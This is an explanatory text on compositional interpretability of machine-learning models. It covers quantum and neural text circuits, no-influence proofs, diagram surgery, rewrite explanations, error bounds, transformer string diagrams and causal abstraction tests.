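The task also doesn't need a quantum computer, since a short program that stores one bit for each person can answer every question about two directions. Duneau and colleagues estimate that the resources needed to simulate their trained circuits exactly grow exponentially with the number of people, but this growth comes from the implementation they chose. They did show that learned boxes can keep working in circuits much larger than the ones they were trained in, when someone supplies the right wiring.

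### Checking the learned boxes against equations

Because each box represents a word, people can write equations the boxes should satisfy. For example, following Bob twice should be the same as following him once, and turning around twice should be the same as not turning at all. Duneau and colleagues computed both sides of such equations and compared them. They could draw one person's state as a point in a ball. For two people, they drew a pair of balls, each showing the possible states of one person given every possible state of the other.

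In the model for two directions, north and south lay almost at opposite poles of the ball. "Turns around" was close to a half-turn, but 30 applications in a row had nearly the same effect as one, when they should have cancelled out. Each application therefore missed by about 180 / 30 = 6 degrees. After 15 applications, the error reaches 90 degrees and the model can no longer distinguish north from south. "Follows" mostly corrected the resulting errors by pushing the state back to the nearest pole. The equation for following twice held approximately. The researchers concluded that the model had learned the rules they intended, with one weakness that its perfect score did not reveal.

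The model for four directions had a more serious fault. It had only one qubit in which to store four directions and placed north close to west and south close to east. In effect, it had learned two directions. One equation that failed was:

Bob turns left. Alice follows Bob. = Alice follows Bob. Alice turns left. Bob turns left.

Both sides should leave Alice and Bob facing the same new direction. When the two people started facing south, the left side gave an even mixture of the two poles, but the right side gave a single definite state.

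The model still scored above 80% because few stories ended with the two people at right angles. To confirm this, the researchers added a sentence to the end of each story. Adding a left or right turn, which puts many pairs at right angles, lowered the accuracy. Adding a turn around barely changed it. Adding "follows" or "goes in the opposite direction of" raised it to 100%, since these verbs set the relation between the two people regardless of what came before. An exact model they built by hand for four directions uses two qubits per person.

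The researchers used the parts of a text circuit to find a fault that did not show up in the accuracy, explain it and predict which stories would go wrong. This is the best evidence so far that these parts are useful to people. The labels alone would not have revealed the fault, because "walks north" and "walks west" were labelled correctly throughout, even though training had given them nearly the same state.

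### The same circuits with neural networks

In 2025, Duneau compared quantum and neural versions of the same circuits. This is a fairer test than the one against GPT-4 because both versions had the circuits' wiring. The stories came from task 6 of bAbI, a set of artificial reading-comprehension tests from 2015. People move between rooms and pick up or drop things, and each question asks whether a person is in a particular place. For example, after "Bill travelled to the kitchen. Bill picked up the football", the question might be "Is Bill in the kitchen?"

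The quantum version used one qubit for each noun, and Duneau simulated it on an ordinary computer. In the neural version, each wire carried between 2 and 50 numbers and each box was a small neural network. Each test compared accuracy on the training stories with accuracy on stories that differed in a particular way. Duneau combined the two into one score:

score = (1 − 2 × drop in accuracy) × training accuracy

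A model that is right 95% of the time on the training stories and 75% of the time on the others scores (1 − 0.4) × 0.95 = 0.57.

| Test | What is new in the other stories | Quantum score | Neural score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | more sentences | about 0.52 | about 0.52 |
| Substitutivity | synonyms, such as "went" for "moved" | about 0.65 | about 0.65 |
| Systematicity | new pairings of people and places | above 0.6 | at most 0.5 |

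In the first two tests, both versions were right 90% to 97% of the time on the training stories and 70% to 80% of the time on the others, so the wiring didn't guarantee that what they learned would carry over to larger texts. In the systematicity test, the more flexible of two neural designs did no better than guessing on new pairings.

Duneau also trained models on stories where some of the answers were deliberately wrong. A model that has learned the rule should still answer those stories correctly. The quantum version did so when up to 30% of the answers were wrong, while the neural version showed no clear pattern and seemed to be memorising stories. Duneau calls the comparison preliminary. The neural networks were small and very sensitive to their training settings, and for some tests there was no time to tune them fully.

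The two versions have the same diagrams and labels, so they have the same abstract interpretation. This supports Tull and colleagues' view that a model's interpretability comes from its compositional structure, while a quantum implementation may at most make the model more efficient.

### "Is somebody in the park?"

Duneau then examined the quantum model from the productivity test by comparing pieces of circuits instead of drawing each box, which also works when a box acts on too many qubits to draw. The method measures the overlap between the states that two pieces produce, considering only what is relevant to the question. An overlap of 1 means the pieces are equivalent, and 0 means they are completely different.

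The model handled the simplest case, "Andrew moved to the park", almost perfectly. Where Andrew was before should make no difference, so "Andrew moved to the kitchen. Andrew moved to the park" should be equivalent to the second sentence alone, but the overlap was only about 0.5. It was also about 0.5 when Clara followed Andrew into the park, although her arrival doesn't change where he is. When Clara arrived first, the overlap was low, though it should have been high.

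Duneau concluded that the model had learned to answer something closer to "Is somebody in the park?" than "Is Andrew in the park?" It often wrongly answered "yes" when another person had been to the place in question. Longer stories contain more such visits, which explains why accuracy fell as stories grew. The errors arose partly because most of the boxes were reversible quantum operations, which cannot erase a person's earlier location. In the 2024 model, "follows" could erase a direction because it discarded a qubit.

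The wires were called "Andrew" and "park", and the question box stood for "Andrew is in the park", but the model again did not do what its labels suggested. It still had a complete abstract interpretation and met Duneau's own definition of compositional interpretability.

### From 39 words to open-ended text

The text in these experiments was far more limited than the contracts, novels and sets of emails that people give to language models in 2026. The 2024 stories used nine expressions for actions, and the bAbI stories and questions used 39 words. *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes the demonstrations of sentence classification on quantum processors as small-scale. Newer work has extended the approach to images, but not to longer texts. Abbaszadeh's system learns objects from pictures with captions, then keeps those representations fixed while it learns relations between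 the objects. It was tested on an IBM processor.

In the H1-1 research, Duneau and colleagues trained their own model and tested GPT-4 only by asking it questions. IoT World Today (2024) nevertheless reported that the research could show how the language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT reach their answers.

Text circuits also depend on a parser, which is software that turns sentences into diagrams. For the 2024 stories, the researchers wrote one that treated phrases such as "walks north" as single boxes. For the bAbI stories, Duneau built the diagrams by hand from a parser's output. In ordinary text, a parser has to work out who "she" or "Bob's sister" is. If it connects "she" to the wrong wire, the circuit will represent a different story, even if every box has the right label and computes the right function. If the parser is a neural network, people can inspect how the circuit reaches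 its answer but not why it is wired that way.

Even a perfect parser would not be enough, because the meaning of a sentence doesn't always follow simply from the meanings of its parts. Duneau left out idioms and words whose meaning depends on context, and chose questions that need no background knowledge. Sentences about beliefs are also difficult. Suppose that "is green" and "reflects light in the 550 nanometre range" describe the same things. Mary may believe that grass is green without believing anything about nanometres. A model that gives both phrases the same meaning, and builds sentences only from the meanings of their parts, can't distinguish the two beliefs. The designer could add a separate version of each phrase to represent Mary's understanding of it, but that makes the vocabulary much larger. Duneau expects compositional models to be better suited to legal documents, logic puzzles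 and formal languages, where meanings follow the grammar more closely.

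## How to derive explanations from a diagram

Tull and colleagues describe three ways to use a labelled diagram to explain why a model gave a particular output, since the labels only give the meaning of each part. A no-influence argument proves that an input can't have affected an output. Diagram surgery replaces part of the model and compares the results. A rewrite explanation derives the output from equations between labelled parts, which makes it the strongest of the three and the hardest to obtain.

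### Proving that an input cannot matter

Take a text circuit for "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire". To find out whether Bob's final state depends on Claire, discard the final states of the other two people:

```
    Bob     discard   discard
     |         |         |
     |      +---------------+
     |      |   spoke to    |
     |      +---------------+
     |         |         |
  +---------------+      |
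  |     hired     |      |
  +---------------+      |
     |         |         |
    Bob      Alice     Claire
```

The proof has two steps:

1. "Spoke to" is a channel, so running it and discarding both outputs is the same as discarding both inputs. Remove the box and put ground symbols on the two wires that entered it.
2. Claire's wire now runs straight from her starting state to a ground symbol. Changing her starting state therefore can't change anything else.

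Only "hired" remains, with Alice's output discarded. If H and S are the stochastic matrices for "hired" and "spoke to", and b, a and c are the starting states of Bob, Alice and Claire, the same proof reads:

P(b′ | b, a, c) = Σ_a′ H(b′, a′ | b, a) · Σ_a″,c′ S(a″, c′ | a′, c) = Σ_a′ H(b′, a′ | b, a)

The sum over S equals 1 because S is a channel, and c disappears with it.

An input B has no influence on an output C if discarding all the other outputs leaves a channel that discards B. When every box is a channel, a reader can often see this in the diagram without algebra, because an input with no upward path to an output can't influence it. A bank could use this to prove that an applicant's postcode can't affect its model's decision, though the applicant's salary might still carry information about where they live.

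The proof requires discarding the other outputs. Observing Claire's final state may reveal something about Alice and therefore about Bob, and how much it reveals can depend on Claire's initial state. Tull and colleagues also warn that the result suits texts that tell events in order. In "Alice hired Bob. Claire had already fired Alice", the second sentence casts doubt on Bob's job, but the circuit has no path from Claire to Bob. The proof is still correct about the model, but the model represents the story incorrectly.

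A fully connected neural network yields no such proofs. Discarding all but one of its outputs removes the other neurons in the top layer. The remaining neuron takes a value from every neuron in the layer below, and each of those depends on every input, so no input's wire ends in a ground symbol. An input could still have no influence if its effects along different paths cancelled exactly, but there is no reason to expect training to produce this. Tull and colleagues expect such cancellation to be at most approximate in a trained deep network, so researchers instead use feature attribution to measure how strong an influence is.

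### Replacing a part and comparing the outputs

A no-influence argument shows that some parts of a diagram do not affect a given output. To find out what the remaining parts contribute, an analyst can replace one of them with a new box, which is called diagram surgery. Do-interventions on causal models are one example, but surgery works on any string diagram, and the new box may have different inputs and outputs from the one it replaces.

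The slipperiness model shows what this adds to changing the input. With the invented functions used earlier, the floor scores 0.6 in summer and 0.3 in spring, although spring has more rain. Changing the input from summer to spring shows that the score falls by 0.3. It can't show why, because the season sets both the sprinkler and the rain. Surgery can change one without the other:

| Model | Sprinkler | Rain | Water on the ground | Slipperiness |
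|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | on | 1 mm | 6 mm | 0.6 |
| Spring | off | 3 mm | 3 mm | 0.3 |
| Summer, sprinkler box replaced by "off" | off | 1 mm | 1 mm | 0.1 |
| Summer, rain box replaced by "3 mm" | on | 3 mm | 8 mm | 0.8 |

Turning off the sprinkler lowers the score by 0.5, and spring's rain raises it by 0.2. Together, these changes account for the fall of 0.3. No season produces either of the last two rows, so nobody could have found them by changing the input.

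This is also a weakness. If the box for total moisture were a neural network trained on the four seasons, its training data would not include 1 mm of rain with the sprinkler off, so its output for that case might mean little. Surgery inside a model can give its boxes inputs as far from their training data as changing the model's own inputs can.

In text circuits, the advantage over changing the input is smaller. Suppose the model answers "yes" to "Is Bob employed?" after the story about Alice and Claire. Tull and colleagues suggest replacing "hired" with "fired" to check that the answer changes. Anyone could make the same change by editing the text, but the diagram also proves that Claire's part is irrelevant, so the analyst can run a smaller circuit without missing anything.

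An analyst can also read an internal wire without altering it by copying it into an extra classifier. Tull and colleagues describe a network that reads a film review one word at a time. Applying its sentiment classifier after every word, instead of only at the end, shows how "not" and "good" change the predicted sentiment. The wire therefore carries information about sentiment, but the analyst has to intervene on the wire to find out whether later boxes use that information.

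Surgery is possible on any model whose parts are accessible, but it explains an output only when both the part removed and its replacement have meanings. For example, setting an unlabelled neuron to zero may change a loan decision, but the applicant learns nothing from this.

### Why counterfactual explanations are not Pearl's counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations are surgery at the very bottom of the diagram, where only the inputs change. Given a model M that turns input x into output y, the method picks a desired output y′ and looks for the input x′ that

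minimises d(x, x′), subject to M(x′) = y′

Here d measures how different two inputs are. Someone has to choose d, and different choices give different explanations. Even with d fixed, several inputs may be equally close.

Despite the similar name, counterfactual explanations differ from the counterfactuals of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models. To calculate one of Pearl's counterfactuals, the analyst infers the noise, changes one variable and recalculates everything that depends on it, as in the example of Mary's headache. For a counterfactual explanation, the analyst changes some inputs, holds the others fixed even if they depend on the changed ones, and recalculates only the model's output, without inferring any noise.

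Suppose a bank approves a loan if salary + 2 × capital is at least 55, with both in thousands of pounds. An applicant with a salary of 30 and capital of 10 scores 50, so the bank refuses the loan. If only the salary may change, the counterfactual explanation is "you would have got the loan with a salary of 35".

Suppose that people save part of what they earn, so that capital = 0.5 × salary + U, where U is noise. The applicant's figures give U = −5. With a salary of 32.5, the same applicant would have had 11.25 in capital and scored 32.5 + 22.5 = 55. In Pearl's sense, the applicant would therefore have got the loan with £2,500 more in salary, not £5,000. If salary had no effect on capital, both methods would give £5,000. The bank's formula does not determine which case applies.

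Tull and colleagues consider two ways to defend the claim that these explanations are Pearl's counterfactuals. One is to treat the inputs themselves as noise variables. But Pearl's noise variables are independent, whereas inputs such as salary and capital usually aren't. The other is to assume that some unknown causal model produced the inputs. They show that the explanation can still differ from Pearl's counterfactual, because an input the explanation holds fixed may causally depend on one it changes.

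An applicant could still use the bank's statement to contest the decision or spot a mistake on the form, since a form listing a salary of 35 and capital of 10 would have passed.

### Deriving an answer from equations

A rewrite explanation starts from the model's diagram with a particular input and replaces pieces of it, one equation at a time, until only the output is left. Every wire and box in the equations must have an interpretation. Without that requirement, hundreds of diagrams tracing numbers through an unlabelled neural network would count as an explanation.

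For a decision list, the derivation is the familiar process of checking the rules. "Age is between 21 and 23" becomes "true", "has two or three prior offences" becomes "true", and the remaining boxes turn these into "predict arrest". Rewriting offers more when the equations describe how boxes interact. Tull and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence story: Bob is in the kitchen, Claire is in the garden, and then Alice follows Bob. The question is where Alice is. They assume that the model's boxes satisfy two equations, which in words are:

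- **Following:** if X follows Y, asking where X is gives the same answer as asking where Y is.
- **Being in a place:** if X is in a place, asking where X is gives that place.

In the starting diagram, the question box sits on Alice's wire and every other final wire is discarded. The derivation can then run as follows:

| Step | Reason | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | All three sentences, then "Where is Alice?" |
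| 1 | Both outputs of "Claire is in the garden" are discarded | Bob is in the kitchen. Alice follows Bob. Where is Alice? |
| 2 | Following | Bob is in the kitchen. Where is Bob? |
| 3 | Being in a place | Kitchen |

Step 1 is a no-influence argument, so it would still hold if the garden were any other place. The other two steps don't depend on the names either. The derivation therefore guarantees the right answer for every story of this form, including untested ones.

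Tull and colleagues also show why most opaque models don't allow this. Suppose a language model treats an employed homeowner as "reliable", and approves a loan when the text says the applicant is reliable. It doesn't follow that the model approves a loan for an employed homeowner. If each text enters a single opaque box, the calculation for "employed homeowner" need not contain the calculation for "reliable", so there is nothing to replace. In a model that reads one word after another, the conclusion does follow if reading "employed" and "homeowner" leaves the model in nearly the same state as reading "reliable", because the loan decision depends only on that state.

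### Where the equations come from

A designer can build the equations into the model. Tull and colleagues suggest splitting each wire in two, with one part for location and the other for everything else. "Follows" then replaces Alice's location with a copy of Bob's, and "where is" reads the location wire. Both equations hold exactly, however training changes the rest of the model. The designer has to know in advance which facts matter and how each word changes them. This is easy for stories about people moving between kitchens and gardens, but much harder for a contract.

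Researchers can also look for equations after training. The checks on trained text circuits show that this is possible, but also that plausible equations may fail even when every label looks right. Researchers have to guess which equations to test, and a large vocabulary allows too many to test them all.

The remaining option is to reward the model during training for satisfying the equations. Tull and colleagues call rewrite explanations their most speculative proposal, because nobody had yet trained a sufficiently rich model with equations like these.

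### Training boxes to satisfy equations

Fan, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024), in *A Pattern Language for Machine Learning Tasks*, developed a general method for training to equations, though for a different purpose. They draw what a model should do as equations between string diagrams. Each equation becomes a penalty for the difference between its two sides, averaged over the data, and training minimises the weighted sum:

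loss = Σ_i α_i · average over x of D_i(left_i(x), right_i(x))

D_i measures the difference between two outputs, and α_i sets how much equation i matters.

The first test was a stack, a store in which the last item in is the first one out. A stack must satisfy two equations. Taking an item from an empty stack must give nothing, and adding an item and then taking one must return the same item and the original stack. The networks learned to store pictures of simple shapes, each compressed to 16 numbers, in a stack of 64 numbers. The stack could faithfully restore up to four shapes, as many as fit side by side. The equations set no limit on the number of items, so they can only have held for small stacks.

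The main experiments trained two boxes to edit one attribute of a picture. "Get" reads the attribute, and "put" changes it to a chosen value:

| Equation | Meaning if the attribute is colour |
|---|---|
| get(d) = label of d | Reading a labelled picture gives the right colour |
| get(put(d, a)) = a | After painting a shape blue, you read "blue" |
| put(d, get(d)) = d | Painting a red shape red changes nothing |
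| put(put(d, a), get(d)) = d | Painting a red shape blue and then red restores the picture |

On pictures of single shapes, the model changed the colour or the shape and kept the other properties. It could also produce orange and cyan shapes, although it was trained only on red, green and blue ones. On handwritten digits, it turned one digit into another while keeping the slant and stroke weight. On photographs of faces labelled only "smiling" or "not smiling", it produced smiles of every degree in between. The evidence is mostly pictures, and Fan and colleagues picked digit examples with strongly contrasting styles.

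The method did not help with text. A network that already rewrote Yelp reviews to change their sentiment was trained further with the equations, with its original objective, or with both. The rewritten reviews had the intended sentiment 84.1%, 85.7% and 85.1% of the time, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. On film reviews from IMDB, "put" often learned to return the text unchanged. This satisfies the last two equations in the table perfectly and violates only the second, and the penalty for that violation was too weak to change the network's behavior.

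A model can also satisfy every equation and still misbehave. Suppose "put" turns a shape upside down whenever it changes the colour. "Get" ignores orientation, and undoing the edit turns the shape back up, so all four equations hold. Fan and colleagues therefore propose a fifth, which they used in their image experiments:

put(put(d, a), b) = put(d, b)

This test reveals the fault when there are three colours, because painting a red shape blue and then green flips it twice, while painting it green directly flips it once. With only two labels, such as "smiling" and "not smiling", the faulty model passes even this test, because changing the label twice restores the original.

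These experiments show that training can make boxes follow equations on simple pictures. They don't yet provide rewrite explanations of a model's answers, and the boxes are ordinary neural networks.

### How errors add up

Trained boxes satisfy their equations only approximately, so a long derivation may end far from what the model computes. For probability channels, a simple limit on the error uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance between two channels with the same inputs and outputs is the largest total variation distance between their output distributions over all inputs.

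Suppose a derivation has k approximate steps, and each replaces one piece of the diagram by another at most ε away. The final diagram is then at most kε from the first:

1. **The rest of the diagram can't increase the error.** Boxes below the replaced piece only choose or mix its inputs, and ε already covers the worst input. Boxes above it process outputs that differ by at most ε, and no channel can make two distributions easier to tell apart. Wires beside it pass through unchanged. Each step therefore moves the whole diagram by at most ε.
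2. **Distances add.** The distance from the first diagram to the last is at most the sum of the distances between neighbouring ones, which is ε + ε + … + ε = kε.

*Graphical Methods in Device-Independent Quantum Cryptography* (Breiner, Miller and Ross, 2017) uses the same two facts for approximate equations between quantum diagrams. *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra* (Lobbia, Różowski and colleagues, 2024) gives general rules for reasoning with diagrams that are equal up to ε. It proves that when two boxes are placed one after another, the total error is at most the sum of their errors, and points out that the total can exceed the larger of the two.

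The matrices from the bus example show this. In rain, M gives a clear road with probability 0.4. N gives an on-time bus with probability 0.8 when the road is clear and 0.3 when there is a jam. If we replace M with a box that gives a clear road in rain with probability 0.5, and N with one that has probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, each replacement is off by 0.1. The probability that the bus is on time in rain rises from 0.50 to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. The total error is 0.15, more than the error of either replacement but within the limit of 0.2.

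With ε = 0.01 and 20 approximate steps, the total error is at most 0.2. If the derivation ends in "kitchen" with certainty, the model must answer "kitchen" at least 80% of the time. With 100 approximate steps, the limit on the error is 1, so the derivation no longer guarantees anything about the model's answer. Exact steps, such as removing a discarded box, add no error.

The limit needs an ε that holds for every input. A training loss like Fan and colleagues' measures the average difference over the data, which can be tiny even if the equation fails completely on rare inputs. Someone therefore has to establish a usable ε separately for a model trained this way.

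Some derivations also use steps that turn an error of ε into a larger one. *Picture-perfect Quantum Key Distribution* (Kissinger, Tull and Westerbaan, 2017) proves with diagrams that an eavesdropper who barely disturbs a quantum channel learns almost nothing. If the disturbance is ε, the eavesdropper's process is within N√ε of one that extracts no information, where N depends on the size of the system. If ε is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01, which is a hundred times larger. The larger error comes from a theorem about quantum processes that the proof uses.

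Neural boxes can be worse because they may amplify differences. If a box multiplies its input by 3, an error of 0.01 becomes 0.03. Ten such boxes in a row increase it to 0.01 × 3¹⁰, or about 590. Treating the network as a probability channel doesn't avoid this. A box that always outputs 0.500 and one that always outputs 0.501 never give the same output, so their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. An analyst must limit how much each box can amplify a difference, or check that the final output is far enough from the decision threshold that the error can't change the decision.

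### When a derivation explains an output

The definition of a rewrite explanation allows one-step derivations. For example, for a box labelled "loan decision", the equation "this application gives 'refuse'" connects a readable input to a readable output. This equation is true and fully labelled, but it only restates the result. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* contrasts explanations that only reproduce a model's outputs with mechanistic ones, which should also account for how the model solves a whole class of problems.

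A useful test of an explanation is how many cases its equations cover. With ten names and 20 places, there are 288,000 stories of the form "X is in P. Y is in Q. Z follows X. Where is Z?" with three different people. All the answers can be derived from the two equations about following and being in a place, whereas a list of 288,000 answers would only restate the model's behaviour. A rule such as "a person who has been hanged is not alive", from another of Tull and colleagues' examples, falls between the list and the two equations, because it covers every story in which the question directly follows a hanging but comes close to repeating the answer.

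Proofs about neural networks make this test measurable. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. Someone who understands nothing about a network can still prove its accuracy by running every possible input. Gross and colleagues wrote proofs using varying amounts of knowledge about the network's mechanism, and found preliminary evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs. An interpretation that was less faithful to the network gave a weaker guarantee. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recommend such proofs for assessing an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

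By this standard, the derivation about Alice explains a good deal, since a few lines replace a huge table. It doesn't explain why the box for "follows" obeys its equation. If that box is a neural network, the explanation stops there unless someone can open the box and label its parts. The derivation also doesn't show that the model goes through the same steps, because replacing one piece of the diagram with an equal one guarantees only that the whole diagram still computes the same function. Surgery on Bob's wire would give better evidence of whether the model uses Bob's location.

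Gross and colleagues studied single-layer networks on a toy task, and even in these, small errors with no discernible pattern built up through the calculation. They identify this as a key obstacle to short proofs and suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical inputs.

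## Testing transformers and other large neural networks

A rewrite explanation needs labelled boxes to start from. Large neural networks have far more boxes than any text circuit, but hardly any of those boxes are labelled.

### Drawing a neuron, a layer and a transformer

Tull and colleagues draw a neuron as a linear model with one extra box on top, an activation function σ:

f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

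A common choice of σ keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A layer consists of several neurons side by side, each of which receives a copy of the inputs. A network is a stack of layers in which the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights, biases and activation functions are the generators. A small network that Tull and colleagues draw, with three inputs and layers of three, two and three neurons, already has 21 weights and 8 biases.

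Transformers fit the same definition. Tull and colleagues draw the encoder, the half of the original transformer design that reads a text. Its variables are L, the set of possible words, X, a list of numbers that represents one word, and Q, K and V, which are further lists of numbers. For a sentence of s words, the encoder works as follows:

1. A box E turns each word into a list of numbers on its own X wire.
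2. A state "pos" adds numbers that depend on the word's position.
3. Several attention heads read all s wires, and the encoder adds their outputs to what the wires already carry.
4. A small feed-forward network, the box MLP, reads the result, and the encoder adds its output too.

An attention head lets the representation of one word draw on those of the others. Here is its diagram, where Xˢ stands for s parallel X wires:

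```
            X^s
             |
           +---+
           | o |
           +---+
             |
      +--------------+
      |     Mult     |
      +--------------+
         |         |
    +---------+    |
    | softmax |    |
    +---------+    |
         |         |
    +---------+    |
    | product |    |
    +---------+    |
      |     |      |
    +---+ +---+  +---+
    | q | | k |  | v |
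    +---+ +---+  +---+
      |     |      |
      +-----+--o---+     copy X^s
               |
              X^s
```

The boxes q, k, v and o are linear maps learned in training. For each pair of words i and j, the head takes the inner product of q(xᵢ) and k(xⱼ), which gives a score. Softmax turns the scores for word i into positive weights that add up to 1, Mult uses them to average the v(xⱼ), and o turns the average back into an X:

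aᵢⱼ = exp(q(xᵢ) · k(xⱼ)) / Σ_m exp(q(xᵢ) · k(x_m))

head(x)ᵢ = o(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ v(xⱼ))

For example, if the scores for one word are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

In a text circuit, grammar determines which people and things a word connects, so two sentences of the same length can have different wiring. A transformer connects every word to every other, so its wiring is the same for all sentences of the same length. If a head has learned to link a verb to its object, that link appears in the weights aᵢⱼ but not in the diagram.

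### Where the labels stop

The transformer can be drawn completely as a string diagram, with a definite set of values for every wire and a definite function for every box, so it is a compositional model. The input words have meanings, although real systems split text into tokens, some of which are meaningless fragments of words. The outputs usually have meanings too. But by default, the spaces X, Q, K and V and the maps q, k, v and o have none. Engineers call the outputs of q, k and v queries, keys and values, but these names describe a role in the calculation. They are the same for every head, and they would be the same in a network with random weights.

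Under the rule for partial interpretations, a generator can have a label only if all its input and output variables have one. E, q, k, v, o and MLP all have X as an input or output, so none of these learned boxes can have a label until someone labels X. An analyst could call X "a word in context", but that label is about as uninformative as "loan decision".

Shared variables cause another difficulty. In Tull and colleagues' signature, all the heads use the same Q, K and V. If researchers work out what the values mean in one head, they have to redraw the model with separate variables for that head before adding that meaning as a label. Otherwise, the label would apply to every other head too.

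For a large network, then, the definition gives each partial label a place and requires the label on a box to match any reading of the function the box computes. It doesn't provide a way to find labels or better boxes. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* makes the search for labels its central problem, and warns that layers and heads may be the wrong places to look. Engineers can often spread one layer's computation over several layers or combine several layers into one, and researchers have found mechanisms that span layers. Sparse features, transcoders and attribution graphs are attempts to find better boxes in a trained network.

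### Whether networks learn human concepts

Anyone searching for labels assumes that the network contains something people can name. Tull and colleagues cite Timo Freiesleben and Gunnar König, who object that nothing in ordinary training requires a network to learn human concepts.

There is evidence that networks often learn such concepts anyway. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, accurately predicted the sentiment of a text or the truth of a statement. Nick Cammarata's estimate that about 70% of sampled GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning is further evidence.

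However, a readable description is weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers often ask a language model to describe a part of a network, then score how well the description predicts when that part is active. Joshi and colleagues cite a finding that these scores can be high even for random structure. They also warn that people looking for patterns may project their own concepts onto a network that works differently.

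Some networks do seem to work differently. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which language models added numbers using trigonometry, which people can understand but don't use for sums. Joshi and colleagues mention that researchers extracted chess concepts from an AI system, which then helped grandmasters improve. This suggests that a network can contain ideas that experts lack but can learn, in which case the set of human-friendly terms has to grow. Duneau's text circuit had learned something close to "somebody is in the park" where its label read "Andrew is in the park".

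Some parts of some networks match human concepts well, and others match them loosely or not at all, so each label has to be tested separately.

### Testing a label by intervention

Causal abstraction provides such a test. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it for neural networks from earlier work on causal models. Researchers write an algorithm with variables and choose the part of the network they think represents each variable. They then check whether changing that part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

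Here is a small invented example, based on a task that Sutter and colleagues use. The input is four bits, and the network must answer "yes" if x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are both true or both false. The obvious algorithm has two variables, "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches", and compares them. A network can do this with four neurons in its first layer, where [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

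n₁ = [x₁ − x₂]₊, n₂ = [x₂ − x₁]₊, n₃ = [x₃ − x₄]₊, n₄ = [x₄ − x₃]₊

answer = 1 − |n₁ + n₂ − n₃ − n₄|

A second layer with two neurons computes the absolute value. An answer of 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no". The sum n₁ + n₂ is 0 if the left pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, so the hypothesis is that n₁ and n₂ together encode whether the left pair matches.

To test it, take the base input 1, 1, 1, 0 and a source input 0, 1, 1, 1:

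- **In the algorithm:** For the base input, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no". In the source input, the left pair doesn't match. Copying that value into the base run means that neither pair matches, and the answer becomes "yes".
- **In the network:** The base input gives (n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄) = (0, 0, 1, 0), and the source input gives (0, 1, 0, 0). Copying n₁ and n₂ from the source run into the base run gives (0, 1, 1, 0). The answer is 1 − |1 − 1| = 1, or "yes".

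The two agree. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and they call the share of such tests in which network and algorithm agree the interchange intervention accuracy. If we run all 256 combinations of base and source, and count any answer below 0.5 as "no", the results are:

| Supposed carrier of "the left pair matches" | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| n₁ and n₂ | 100% |
| n₁ alone | 66% |
| No neurons, so nothing changes | 50% |

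Neuron n₁ passes some tests. With the same base input and a source that starts 1, 0, copying n₁ alone gives the right answer, so a researcher who tried only such sources would label the wrong part.

Lorenz and Tull write the requirement as an equation between string diagrams:

τ ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ

Q_L is a query on the network, Q_H is the matching query on the algorithm, and τ translates values in the network into values in the algorithm. Translating first and then running the algorithm must give the same result as running the network and then translating. Unlike the agreement condition in Tull and colleagues' definition, causal abstraction therefore provides evidence about a part's function that doesn't come from its label.

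In trained networks, a variable is rarely confined to a few neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore train a reversible map that turns a layer's activity into new coordinates. They copy some coordinates from the source run and convert the result back into neuron activity. In the small network, suitable coordinates are n₁ + n₂ and n₁ − n₂. Copying only the sum gives 100% accuracy, because the second layer uses nothing else.

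That map is linear, like most maps researchers use. They often justify the restriction with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store each piece of information along directions in activation space. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, and there is evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways.

### When almost any algorithm fits

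Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activity.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activity that leads to it.
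- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers the interventions researchers normally use, which copy values from runs on other inputs. Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random starting weights almost surely lose no information, if one ignores rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.

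With four bits, a rival algorithm that compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, and then compares the two results, always gives the same answers as the original. The small network doesn't work this way, and no map can make the rival fit it, because its first layer loses information. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both set all four neurons to 0. Under the rival algorithm, copying "x₁ matches x₃" from these two sources into the base 0, 0, 0, 0 should give different answers, but the network must give the same answer for both.

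Suppose the first layer also has four spare neurons that hold x₁ to x₄ and that no later neuron uses. The network computes what it did before, but a map can now make the rival fit. One of the map's coordinates records whether x₁ = x₃, computed from the spare neurons. Changing that coordinate usually gives a combination of coordinate values that no input produces. The map's designer can send that combination to any unused pattern of activity, including one in which n₁ to n₄ lead to the rival's answer. The rival then seems to describe the network, even though the map makes the comparison.

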